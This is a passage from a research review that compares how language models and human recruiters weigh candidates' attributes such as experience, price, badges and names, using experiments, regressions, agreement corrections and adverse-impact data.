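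A 2021 French correspondence study found callback rates about 30% lower for applicants of North African origin. A gap of 0.05 standard deviations in expected acceptance looks too small to account for that. The researchers who cite the French study suggest that discrimination may be weaker in freelancing, where contracts are short and mistakes matter less. The recruiters who took part in their own study may also differ from employers in general.

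The researchers estimated the weights separately by gender and by origin to test whether the attributes count differently for different groups. The table shows some of the results for interest, in points out of 10.

| Attribute | Men | Women | European origin | Middle Eastern or North African origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 more a day | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| First completed job | +0.23 | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.37 |
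| Reputation badge | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Ten more years of experience | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.29 | +0.36 |
| Second described job | +0.44 | +0.54 | +0.49 | +0.52 |

They conclude that there is little evidence that the weights differ. None of the gaps in the table is significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the weights are the same. A badge was worth 0.16 points more for men than for women, with an interval from about −0.11 to +0.43 if we treat the two estimates as independent. Recruiters may therefore give men and women the same credit for a badge, or give men several times as much. The largest group difference in the Malt experiment with a language model was 0.071 points, and 8,692 human ratings could not reliably detect a difference that small.

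### Forced choices about AI skills

Researchers can also ask recruiters to choose between candidates without offering them any matches. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, did this with 1,725 people who had hiring experience, most of them in the United Kingdom or the United States. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for a software engineer, graphic designer or office assistant, and chose whom to interview from each pair. They made 22,195 choices in total.

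One candidate in each pair might list AI skills, either without proof or with a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university. Listing them raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. For example, recruiters chose a candidate with a technology-company certificate over an otherwise similar candidate without AI skills 62% of the time. The effect was strongest for software engineers and weakest for graphic designers.

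Stephany and colleagues argue that forced choices reduce the temptation to give socially acceptable answers, because favouring one attribute means giving up another. This works when the candidates differ in several ways, as when a recruiter chooses between a 60-year-old with AI skills and a 32-year-old without them. It works less well when the AI skill is the only intended difference, because the recruiter gives up nothing by choosing the candidate who has it and can easily guess what the researchers are studying.

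The evidence that certificates add to a plain claim of AI skills is weak. For office assistants with less education, a university certificate had a weight of 1.02 in log-odds and self-reported skills had a weight of 0.93, each with a standard error of 0.14. The difference is well within chance, although the researchers say the certificate clearly outweighed self-reported skills. The LinkedIn and company certificates had smaller weights than self-reported skills.

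Recruiters' weights varied with how often they used AI. Those who used it daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Those who used it monthly or less were close to indifferent for most roles and skills, choosing candidates with AI skills around 50 to 55% of the time. The researchers did not assign AI use at random, so some other difference between the recruiters may explain the gap. Even so, an average weight depends on which recruiters are in the sample.

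### Credentials and callbacks

Large enough correspondence studies can also test whether credentials help some groups more than others. In 2016 and 2017, before employers had today's language models, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in the United States (*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, 2026). Each advertisement received four résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications.

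In management jobs, Black men received 5.1 percentage points fewer callbacks than White men. In office and administrative jobs the gap was 1.7 points. The researchers explain the difference by how employers evaluate applicants. In their model, an employer forms an overall judgement from a subjective impression and from verifiable evidence:

judgement = *E* · impression + (1 − *E*) · evidence

The weight *E* is larger in jobs that need analytical and interpersonal skills and smaller in routine jobs. The model assumes that impressions of minority applicants are noisier but that verifiable evidence is equally reliable for everyone, so the extra noise in judgements of minority applicants is proportional to *E*². If *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, other things equal, this extra noise becomes 16 times as large, and the model predicts fewer callbacks for minority applicants when employers are selective.

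This prediction assumes that employers do not fully adjust for the noise, whereas employers in Phelps's theory do. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that full adjustment would weaken or even reverse their prediction, and they cite evidence that managers often fail to adjust.

The central test uses two credentials that raised callbacks: an internship in sales and client work, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs with low *E*, the internship narrowed the callback gap between White men and the other applicants by an estimated 4.1 percentage points, and the skills narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in those jobs was about 2 points, so these estimates imply that either credential would close it, but they are too imprecise to establish this. In jobs with high *E*, the credentials did not help the other applicants any more than they helped White men.

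Braun and colleagues interpret this to mean that credentials narrow gaps only where employers use structured criteria. However, they inferred *E* from a national database of the tasks in each occupation and did not observe how any employer screened applicants. They assigned the credentials at random, so the narrowing within low-*E* jobs is a causal effect, but those jobs may differ from management jobs in other ways. In a separate check, they found smaller gaps in occupations whose advertisements more often mentioned tests, certificates or background checks.

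Another possible explanation, which callback data alone cannot rule out, is that employers consider how likely an applicant is to accept an offer. If employers believe that well-qualified minority graduates will receive many offers, a credential could make them more interested in such an applicant but less confident that the applicant would accept. If they believe this more strongly about management jobs, the credential would close less of the gap for those jobs.

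### Volunteers, low stakes and noise

Unlike employers in a correspondence study, recruiters in a rating experiment choose to take part. Those who responded to Deschamps and colleagues had completed more jobs on the platform than average, and the researchers could not invite the largest firms. Reweighting the sample to resemble the platform's users barely changed the weights for interest. But reweighting corrects only for recorded characteristics, and people who volunteer to improve a matching system may read profiles more carefully than others.

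The stakes are also much lower than in hiring. Recruiters received €50 whether or not they rated honestly, so only the freelancer recommendations gave them a reason to rate carefully. In a follow-up survey, 96% of 60 recruiters said at least one recommended freelancer was relevant. This is weak evidence that the ratings were accurate, because most of the 348 recruiters did not answer the survey and the platform also filtered the recommendations by the skills, budget and experience that recruiters had stated directly.

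Recruiters spent a median of 17 seconds on each profile, which is within the range of estimates for real résumés. Tiredness can still affect ratings. In the Pennsylvania study, employers rated résumés in blocks of ten, with a short break after each block, and rated faster towards the end of each one. The penalty for candidates who were not white men was larger in the second half of each block, though it did not grow over the study as a whole.

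Random variation in ratings makes average weights less precise but does not bias them. With 8,692 ratings, the average weight of a second described job was 0.48 points, with a standard error of only 0.047. For a single recruiter with 25 ratings, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, larger than the weight itself, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of what any one recruiter values. To make individual recommendations, Deschamps and colleagues therefore shrank each recruiter's weights with ridge regression.

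Inattention biases the measured weights toward zero. If recruiters gave a fifth of their ratings without looking at the profile, every weight would shrink to four-fifths of its true size, but the ratios between the weights would stay the same.

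## Comparing a model's weights with recruiters' weights

Comparing how a language model and recruiters weigh applicants' attributes requires estimating the difference between their weights and the uncertainty in that difference. Hoffmann and colleagues propose an experiment to measure the difference but do not run it. Recruiters would rate the same invented profiles that the model scored, with recommendations of real freelancers as the incentive, and researchers would analyse both sets of ratings in the same way.

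### One regression for both screeners

In the ideal test, the model and the recruiters rate the same profiles for the same jobs and answer the same question. Researchers then put all the ratings into one regression:

rating*ᵢₚ* = α*ᵢ* + Σ*ₖ* β*ₖ* · x*ₚₖ* + Σ*ₖ* γ*ₖ* · (x*ₚₖ* · model*ᵢ*) + ε*ᵢₚ*

Here model*ᵢ* equals 1 if screener *i* is a language model and 0 if it is a recruiter. The recruiters' average weight on attribute *k* is β*ₖ* and the model's weight is β*ₖ* + γ*ₖ*, so γ*ₖ* is the difference between them. As in the recruiter experiment, the baseline α*ᵢ* removes differences in how generously screeners rate. Deschamps and colleagues used an equation of this form to compare recruiters' ratings with other people's predictions of those ratings, and it would work equally well for comparing recruiters with a model.

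Almost all of the uncertainty in γ would come from the recruiters. In the freelance experiment, 348 recruiters gave a reputation badge a weight of 0.23 points, with a standard error of 0.065. Even if we knew the model's weight exactly, it would have to differ from the recruiters' weight by about 0.13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scoring more profiles with the model would not help. The result would also apply only to that model.

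Testing whether a model treats groups differently in a way that recruiters do not would require a three-way interaction between the attribute, the group and the type of screener. Samples of this size are too small to estimate that interaction, since the recruiter experiment could not precisely estimate even the simpler difference in weights between men and women.

### Why the same weight can look different

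Even when a model and a recruiter score the same profiles, their raw coefficients may differ because they use the scale differently. A model that keeps its scores between 6 and 8 will have smaller coefficients than a recruiter who uses the whole range from 1 to 10, even if both would rank every pair of candidates the same way.

Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of that screener's ratings makes recruiters' weights look too small if their ratings are noisier than the model's. Suppose that a model and a group of recruiters both give a skill 0.6 points, and that the attributes produce a standard deviation of 1.2 in both sets of ratings. The model adds no noise, but the recruiters add random variation with a standard deviation of 1.6, so their ratings have a total standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. In standard deviation units, the skill is worth 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 to the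 model and 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3 to the recruiters. The model appears to weight the skill two-thirds more heavily, even though the weights are equal.

This may partly explain a common finding outside hiring. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that language models standing in for human participants often produce larger effects than people, and sometimes significant effects where the original study found none. Less noise would produce both results. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), which had models fill in psychological questionnaires, the models' answers were more internally consistent than people's on 16 of 18 scales. The models also seemed to exaggerate the relationships between traits, but the exaggeration almost disappeared after the researchers corrected the human data for noise.

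In forced choices, small logit weights can mean either weak preferences or inconsistent choices. The equation an analyst fits can affect which of the two they report. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared people's and models' choices between risky prospects. Under one equation, people appeared to be far more averse to risk than the models and to distort probabilities far more. Under another, which fitted about equally well, people resembled most of the models in both respects and differed only in how consistently they chose the option they valued more.

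Some equations estimate values and consistency separately. *Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) uses one, the generalised multinomial logit, which lets people differ both in their weights and in a multiplier on all the weights, which reflects consistency. The same distinction helps check any comparison between a model and recruiters. If the model's weights are all about twice the recruiters', the model may just be more consistent, but consistency alone cannot explain why a model would give experience ten times the recruiters' weight and a badge half their weight.

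### Ratios and noise-adjusted agreement

Ratios of weights cancel out both the noise in forced choices and differences in how screeners use a rating scale. If recruiters' logit weights are 0.5 for a year of experience and 0.25 for a certificate, and a model's are 1.0 and 0.5, both would trade one year of experience for two certificates.

Reusens and colleagues fitted one set of weights to each language model. They saw no need to let the weights vary within a model, because its architecture and settings stayed the same. Recruiters' weights differ, so a comparison with them needs an equation that lets the weights vary between people. A ratio of average weights may describe none of the recruiters. Ratios are also imprecise when the denominator is small or uncertain.

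Researchers can also compare the judgements themselves, allowing for noise in the human ones. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that the correlation between human ratings and any prediction of them cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variance that is not noise. If the average of several recruiters' ratings has a reliability of 0.64, the highest possible correlation is 0.8, so a model that reaches 0.72 is at 90% of the maximum.

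For choices, *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, gives a similar correction. It assumes that there is one right answer, that each person finds it with probability *r*, and that mistakes are random. With two candidates, two recruiters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between recruiters = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If recruiters agree with each other 68% of the time, the probability *r* that a recruiter finds the right answer is 0.8. A model that finds the right answer with probability *m* agrees with a recruiter with probability *m* · *r* + (1 − *m*) · (1 − *r*). If they agree 62% of the time, *m* is (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 70%. A perfect model would agree with individual recruiters 80% of the time, more often than they agree with one another. *TripScore* had three possible answers, and the correction raised a model's agreement from 60% to 69%.

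The correction is reliable only if there is a single right answer. If half the recruiters want a cheap freelancer and the other half want an experienced one, they disagree because their needs differ, but the formula counts their disagreement as error.

### The two freelance experiments side by side

For freelancers, the closest we have to the ideal test combines the Malt experiment on Gemini 2.0 Flash with the experiment on recruiters by Deschamps and colleagues. Both used profiles modelled on a large European freelance marketplace in France, probably the same one. Neither team published a comparison, so we built the table from their separate estimates, using standard deviations of 1.3 points for the model and 1.97 for recruiters.

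| Change in the profile | Model, points | Recruiters, points | Model, SD units | Recruiters, SD units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 years of experience | +2.25 | +0.13 | +1.73 | +0.06 |
| From 5 to 9 years of experience | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| First completed project | +0.63 | +0.23 | +0.48 | +0.12 |
| Reputation badge | about +0.31 | +0.23 | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Daily rate €100 lower, below target or budget | about −0.48 | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
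| Daily rate €100 higher, above target or budget | −0.3 to −0.5 | −0.43 | −0.2 to −0.4 | −0.22 |
| Remote work only | −0.50 (job is on-site) | +0.05 (any job, not significant) | −0.38 | +0.02 |
| Master's degree | +0.06 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Woman's name | 0.00 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Arabic, Middle Eastern or North African name | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.00 | −0.01 |

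The model and the recruiters both gave little weight, on average, to a master's degree and the freelancer's name. Both also favoured higher rates up to the client's target or budget, and lower rates beyond it.

The model and the recruiters differ by far the most in how they weigh experience, but much of that difference may come from the study design. The model's briefs required five years, so a freelancer with one year didn't qualify. Recruiters had their own jobs in mind, many of which may have suited a junior. The recruiters' figures also give every extra year the same effect, which could hide a steep penalty for beginners. Between five and nine years, where every freelancer meets the requirement, the two weights are close.

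The large gap for remote work has a similar explanation. The model's penalty applies when the job is on-site, but the figure for recruiters averages over all their jobs. Deschamps and colleagues report the share of the platform's offers that require on-site work as about 17% in the text of their paper and 9% in a table. With either share, if the model took off half a point for on-site jobs and nothing for the rest, its average penalty would be less than 0.1 points. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that recruiters who needed someone in person strongly penalized freelancers who only worked remotely.

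The difference in how the model and recruiters weighed reputation is harder to explain away. In standard deviation units, the model gave a first project four times the recruiters' weight and a badge twice their weight. Noise in the recruiters' ratings probably accounts for some of this, but the units also depend on the profiles. Without the freelancers who had only one year of experience, the standard deviation of the model's scores would have been about 0.73 instead of 1.3, and the weight of a first project would have been 0.86 units instead of 0.48. Comparing the ratio of the two weights does not settle the matter either. The model gave a badge half the weight of a first project, and recruiters gave the two about equal weight, but the interval for the recruiters' ratio runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.8 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so it includes the model's ratio.

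Other differences between the experiments also rule out a strict reading:

- The model scored full-stack developers for versions of a single vacancy, while recruiters rated freelancers in nine job categories.
- Recruiters saw only profiles with the skills they had asked for. The model also saw freelancers with the wrong skills, so the weight on skills has no human counterpart.
- The model estimated the probability of hiring. Recruiters rated their interest on the assumption that the freelancer would accept.

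The difference in the questions matters most for price. Recruiters thought cheaper freelancers were more likely to accept an offer, so if the model's answers reflect the chance of acceptance, that should have reduced its penalty for low rates. Without that effect, the penalty may be larger than the table shows.

### People and models rating the same descriptions

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, October 2026) makes a more direct comparison, although its human raters were members of the public rather than recruiters. The human raters and eleven openly available models read the same short descriptions of invented people. One of the four tasks was hiring in the United States. About 500 Americans each saw eight applicants and rated how likely they would be to hire each one. The applicants varied in gender, race, education, registered political party and other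 attributes. Each model rated all 192 descriptions 200 times with the answer scale in its normal order and 200 times with the labels reversed.

Across the four tasks, the models reproduced people's biases only in part and sometimes reversed them. For example, people in Germany felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles. On an eleven-point scale of pay fairness, Llama 3.1 70B rated women's salaries 0.46 points closer to "unfairly low" than men's. The difference in people's ratings was in the opposite direction and was not significant.

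Weeber and colleagues suggest that varying many attributes at once affects people and models differently. It hides the study's purpose from people, who then have less reason to give socially acceptable answers. In a model, an explicit mention of race or gender may instead trigger behaviour learned in post-training. Bias against the same groups persisted in tasks that measured it less openly.

The design comes close to the ideal test because the people and the models received the same descriptions and almost the same wording. However, the researchers fitted separate regressions to the people and to each model, so they did not directly test the differences. The raters also lacked hiring experience, so they may have judged applicants by general attitudes, whereas a recruiter would think about the job.

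### What people believe recruiters want

A model's weights could also resemble what people *think* recruiters prefer, which Deschamps and colleagues measured too. In spring 2026, they asked 806 freelancers and 353 recruiters on the platform to look at 25 invented profiles each and predict the average interest that recruiters in the earlier experiment had expressed. Participants could expect to earn more if their predictions were more accurate.

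The table shows how each attribute changed the recruiters' ratings and the two groups' predictions, in points out of 10.

| Attribute | Recruiters' ratings | Freelancers' predictions | Rival recruiters' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 more a day | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| First completed project | +0.23 | +0.37 | +0.40 |
| Reputation badge | +0.23 | +0.57 | +0.49 |
| Ten more years of experience | +0.31 | +0.47 | +0.42 |
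| Second described job | +0.48 | +0.42 | +0.41 |
| Prestigious former employers | +0.08 | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Master's degree | +0.06 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Remote work only | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Middle Eastern or North African origin | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.13 |

Freelancers overestimated the value of a badge, experience and prestigious employers, and greatly underestimated how much a higher rate would put recruiters off. Rival recruiters made errors in the same directions, but their errors about experience and prestige were smaller and not statistically significant. Both groups overestimated the value of a first project, though these errors are significant only at the 10% level.

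Averaged over both groups, the predictors gave a badge 2.4 times its real weight, a second described job 0.9 times and the daily rate 0.3 times. Using more of the scale would have raised every weight by the same factor, so it cannot alone explain these differences. Experience in the market did not seem to improve their predictions. Only 20% of participants could name at least two of the three attributes that mattered most to recruiters.

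A language model may therefore reproduce people's beliefs about what recruiters prefer instead of recruiters' actual preferences, though no experiment has yet tested this. Much of what people write about hiring is advice on what employers want, and the people giving it may be as mistaken as the participants here. The Malt prompt also asked for the probability of hiring, which is a prediction and so closer to these participants' task than to the recruiters'.

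The existing weights neither confirm nor refute this conjecture. The model's weight for a badge, 0.24 standard deviations, is between the recruiters' 0.12 and the freelancers' prediction of 0.32. Its weights for a master's degree (0.05) and a large or prestigious former employer (0.03) are close to the recruiters' and well below the freelancers' predictions of 0.09 and 0.13. The freelancers also predicted a small penalty for Middle Eastern or North African origin, but the model applied none on average.

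To test the conjecture properly, researchers would give a model the profiles from the experiment and ask it, in separate requests, how interested it would be in hiring each freelancer and what average rating recruiters gave. They could then use the pooled regression to compare each set of answers with the recruiters' ratings and with the predictions. If the model's stated interest matched the predictions better than it matched the ratings, the conjecture would have some support.

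### The Labor Market Turing Test

*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) compares how working recruiters and a language model judged the same candidates. In 2020, the researchers had hired 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador for what they presented as a consulting job. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies, from warehouse assistant to software developer, by choosing between two candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had similar education, experience and age, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. Between 17 and 40 recruiters judged each of the 100 combinations of a vacancy and two candidates.

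The researchers later had GPT-4o mini, now an old model, make the same choices in three teams of 277:

- *Robots* received only the instructions for the task.
- *Avatars* also received the background of one of the recruiters, including test scores and personality traits, with instructions to impersonate that person.
- *Clones* did the same, but saw only the parts of each application that their recruiter had opened, and took the vacancies in the recruiter's order.

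A fourth team, the *Randomistas*, tossed a coin. Abril and colleagues then measured how often each screener picked the candidate whom most of the Robots had picked. Screeners saw different pairs, and agreement was harder to reach on some pairs than on others, so a simple percentage would not be comparable. The researchers therefore used a *two-parameter item-response model*, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from the answers to questions of varying difficulty:

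P(screener *i* makes the Robots' choice in pair *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α*ⱼ* · (μ*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)))

The screener's score μ*ᵢ*, which the researchers call "machina", corresponds to a student's ability. The location β*ⱼ*, which corresponds to a question's difficulty, is the score at which a screener has a 50% chance of making the Robots' choice. The differentiation α*ⱼ* measures how sharply that chance rises with the score. For a fairly typical pair, with a location of −1 and a differentiation of 0.4, a screener with a score of 0 would make the Robots' choice 60% of the time, and one with a score of 1.77 would make it 75% of the time.

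The table gives the results on a scale where the recruiters have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Team | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| Avatars | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| Clones | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Recruiters | 0 | 1.00 |
| Randomistas | −0.30 | 0.98 |

The recruiters were much closer to the coin-tossing Randomistas than to any of the model's teams. Abril and colleagues found that a mixture of 89% Randomistas and 11% Robots best reproduced the distribution of the recruiters' scores.

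Some of the distance between the Robots and the recruiters comes from using the Robots' own majority choice as the benchmark, since they were bound to agree with it most. If the benchmark had been the recruiters' majority choice, the recruiters would have scored higher and the Robots lower. The test measures how closely choices match one model's usual choices, not how good they are.

The unit of measurement also mostly reflects chance. All the Randomistas followed the same rule, so their scores differed only because of how their ten coin tosses fell. Yet their scores varied as much as the recruiters' did. Ten choices per person are too few to distinguish a recruiter who tends to agree with the model from one who does not. This could also be why the recruiters' age, education, personality and test results together explained only 9% of the variation in their scores. Abril and colleagues interpret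 that low figure as a sign that the score captures a new dimension of behaviour.

The differences between the model's teams are more informative. Having the model impersonate a recruiter moved the average by only 0.24. Also restricting it to what that recruiter had read, in the same order, moved the average by a further 0.73. The gap between the model and the recruiters may therefore come largely from how much of each application they used, and less from who the recruiters were.

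### Different values or human noise

The 89% depends only on recruiters' agreement with the Robots, so it cannot show what share of recruiters, or of their decisions, were random. A recruiter with firm preferences unrelated to the Robots' would match them about half the time, as would a recruiter who chose at random. For example, if the Robots consistently favoured slightly longer experience and a recruiter consistently favoured the better-known school, the recruiter would appear to choose at random.

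The same data could help to separate the two explanations, because about 28 recruiters, on average, judged each pair of candidates. If they all chose at random, a candidate's share of the choices would fall between about 31% and 69% in 95% of pairs. More lopsided results than that would show that recruiters shared preferences, whatever the Robots chose. Finding preferences that are stable but differ between recruiters would require each recruiter to judge the same pair more than once, for instance by seeing it again later with the order reversed.

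Either explanation is possible given how the candidates were chosen. They were deliberately matched, so even a recruiter with clear and sensible weights would often choose almost evenly between them. Agreement with the Robots was also lower for vacancies that required a university degree, where recruiters may have been less sure what to look for or may have looked for something else.

In the freelance experiment, by contrast, recruiters clearly shared a preference for profiles that described a second job. But the second job explained at most 1.5% of the variation in their ratings, whereas experience explained 69% of the variation in the Malt model's scores. Most of the rest of the variation in recruiters' ratings must come from noise, real differences between recruiters, and profile details that the equation omits. A low correlation between a model's scores and a recruiter's ratings would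 therefore be weak evidence that the two weigh attributes differently.

### Whether recruiters' preferences should be the target

Hoffmann and colleagues present recruiters as a benchmark for models, but say it is an open question whether models should be aligned with human preferences, and how to do so without copying human biases. There is a good practical case for aligning them. The recruiter's client will work with the person hired, so a ranking that doesn't reflect what the client wants wastes time. Recruiters may also know things about a job that aren't in the written brief.

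In the Ecuador experiment, the Clones came closest to the recruiters largely because they read less of each application. An employer would hardly consider that an improvement, so closer resemblance to recruiters does not necessarily make a model better. Copying recruiters' random errors would also be pointless, so a model should reproduce at most the judgements that remain once those errors have averaged out.

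Abril and colleagues go further and argue that when two candidates are equally qualified, the fair rule is to give each an equal chance. By this standard, a recruiter who is close to a coin toss is fairer than a model that always prefers the same kind of candidate, because the model consistently decides on an irrelevant difference. But recruiters can split evenly on average even if some always favour men and others always favour women. Abril and colleagues also cite earlier analyses of this experiment among the evidence that recruiters' choices are prone to bias against women, migrants and gay people. Being close to the Randomistas therefore does not establish that the recruiters were fair.

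Castleman and colleagues propose a target that does not depend on recruiters. They define a valid screener as one that picks the demonstrably better qualified candidate and declines to choose between equally qualified ones. Like the coin toss, this favors neither candidate in a tie, but it leaves the decision to a person. The definition gives no guidance on the trade-offs that most real choices involve.

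The right target for a model's weights seems to depend on the attribute. Clients can reasonably differ on price and remote work, so the individual recruiter's weights are a sensible target for those attributes, and the average across recruiters is a poor substitute. An average penalty near zero for remote-only freelancers is wrong both for a client who needs someone on-site and for a freelancer whom that client will reject. An employer that wants equal treatment should aim for zero weight on names, whatever recruiters do. Recruiters' weights on qualifications such as experience and degrees are evidence of what the job needs, but recruiters and the model can make the same mistake, and comparing their weights would not reveal it.

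## Evidence from real applicants and systems in use

Most of the experiments so far used invented candidates. Observational studies use real applications, and sometimes the decisions that followed. But these studies don't assign attributes at random, so confounding is a problem again.

It is harder to infer how applicants' attributes are weighed when the analyst can't see all the information used. A language model's score depends on the text it receives: the instructions, the job description and the résumé. An analyst who has all of that text has everything that differed between applicants. Part of a recruiter's information is hidden, since the recruiter may remember an applicant from an earlier vacancy. Commercial products can also use information from outside the application. Manatal, one of two products that Privacy International tested, collects public social media data to build profiles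 of applicants.

Even with the full text, the analyst has to turn it into variables, and real attributes move together. If two attributes have a correlation of ρ, a regression that includes both multiplies the standard error of each weight by

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

compared with uncorrelated attributes. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 2.3, so the analyst needs about five times as many applications for the same precision.

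### GPT-4 and human raters on 736 real résumés

Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, compared ratings by GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, with human ratings of 736 résumés that real applicants had sent to 20 openings for project managers, accountants, salespeople and engineers. Eight students provided the human ratings, with four rating each résumé. The students and the model rated work experience, skills, education and certifications separately, each from 1 to 5.

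The table shows how closely GPT-4's ratings followed the students' average. Kappa measures how often two raters give exactly the same rating, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Overall correlation | Range across the four job titles | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.59 | 0.15 |
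| Skills | 0.38 | 0.34 to 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.57 | 0.04 |

Kappa is lower partly because differences in leniency reduce it but don't affect a correlation. GPT-4 tended to rate skills higher and certifications lower than the students did.

Noise in the human ratings probably explains little of the disagreement. The students agreed well with one another (an average kappa of 0.79), and their ratings of a subset of 60 résumés correlated at about 0.9 with those of three professionals with recruiting experience. But the students had met to settle how to rate each job, so some of their agreement came from rules that GPT-4 never received.

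The researchers read the cases in which the two ratings differed by at least two points and recorded 595 reasons for disagreement. In 415 of them, the students and the model had used different scoring criteria. For example, when a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, students gave a 3 for meeting the requirement and GPT-4 gave a 1. The original prompt did not explain what a 3 meant and included an instruction to be strict. The model was also rating "certifications/extracurricular match", whereas the students rated certifications alone. The low correlation for certifications is therefore poor evidence that the model and the students value certificates differently.

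Other disagreements came from how GPT-4 interpreted the evidence. It gave one applicant a 4 for skills because it treated five years as a project manager as evidence of proficiency in Word and Excel, which the résumé did not mention. It also misread some job requirements, in one case treating a job that required a bachelor's degree as requiring only high school.

Vaishampayan and colleagues then tried three longer prompts on 198 résumés with large disagreements. The table shows how many of GPT-4's ratings exactly matched the students'.

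| Criterion | Original prompt | Scoring criteria added | Step-by-step instructions | Steps and a rated example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications | 34 | 108 | 119 | 122 |
| Education | 62 | 102 | 110 | 88 |
| Skills | 42 | 47 | 45 | 57 |
| Work experience | 65 | 70 | 60 | 68 |

Choosing résumés for their large disagreements exaggerates the improvement. GPT-4 rated each résumé once, at a temperature that allowed some randomness, so some of the disagreements were probably due to chance and would have disappeared if the original prompt had been run again. The researchers do not report such a run. The improvement for certifications is probably too large to be due to chance alone, and differences in scoring criteria had been most common there.

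The study cannot show how heavily GPT-4 weights each criterion, because neither the model nor the students combined the four ratings into an overall score. Estimating the weights would require overall judgements and a regression of those judgements on the résumés' attributes.

The differences between demographic groups are also hard to interpret. Asian and White applicants differed by 0.77 standard deviations in the students' ratings of work experience and by 0.33 in GPT-4's. The analysis combined all four job titles, although 56% of the Asian applicants had applied for engineering jobs, compared with 14% of the White applicants. Because the students and GPT-4 rated the same résumés, they must have responded differently to something that varied between the groups. Vaishampayan and colleagues take the larger human gaps as a sign of human bias, but the difference could have been in how the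 students and GPT-4 responded to race, the job or the kind of experience. For certifications, the gap between men and women was larger in GPT-4's ratings (0.38) than in the students' (0.03).

### Adverse impact across 4 million applications

With data on selection decisions, analysts can check whether groups pass at different rates. *Adverse impact* is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. The usual American measure is

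impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Researchers usually also require the difference to be statistically significant. In this invented example, one vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 for B |
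| Finance job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 for A |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

There is adverse impact in each job but not in the combined figures. The 20-point gap in each job is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 applicants per group instead of 200, the same gap would be only 1.3 standard errors.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this masking in about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all of them between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a statistical model compares their play with that of the employer's current staff. The system is not a language model and does not read résumés, so the study is evidence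 about how averages can hide group differences, but not about how language models weigh attributes.

Across all positions, the vendor recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios are 0.91 for Asian and 0.90 for Black applicants, well above 0.8. When the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants.

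These are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives them as shares of applicants. A higher share of people, 30.7% of Black and 18.5% of Asian applicants, applied to at least one affected position. The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because a gap is more likely to be significant in a position with many applicants.

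The method may flag some positions by chance, because it compares each group with whichever group had the highest selection rate in that position, and the highest of several rates tends to be partly luck. The researchers corrected for testing many positions, which does not fully solve this problem. But the same method flagged only 0.5% of positions for White applicants and 0.8% for Hispanic applicants, so chance cannot explain most of the results. A bigger limitation is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

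An impact ratio, like an average gap in scores, does not show a screener's weights. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell how much of the gap reflected differences relevant to the work.

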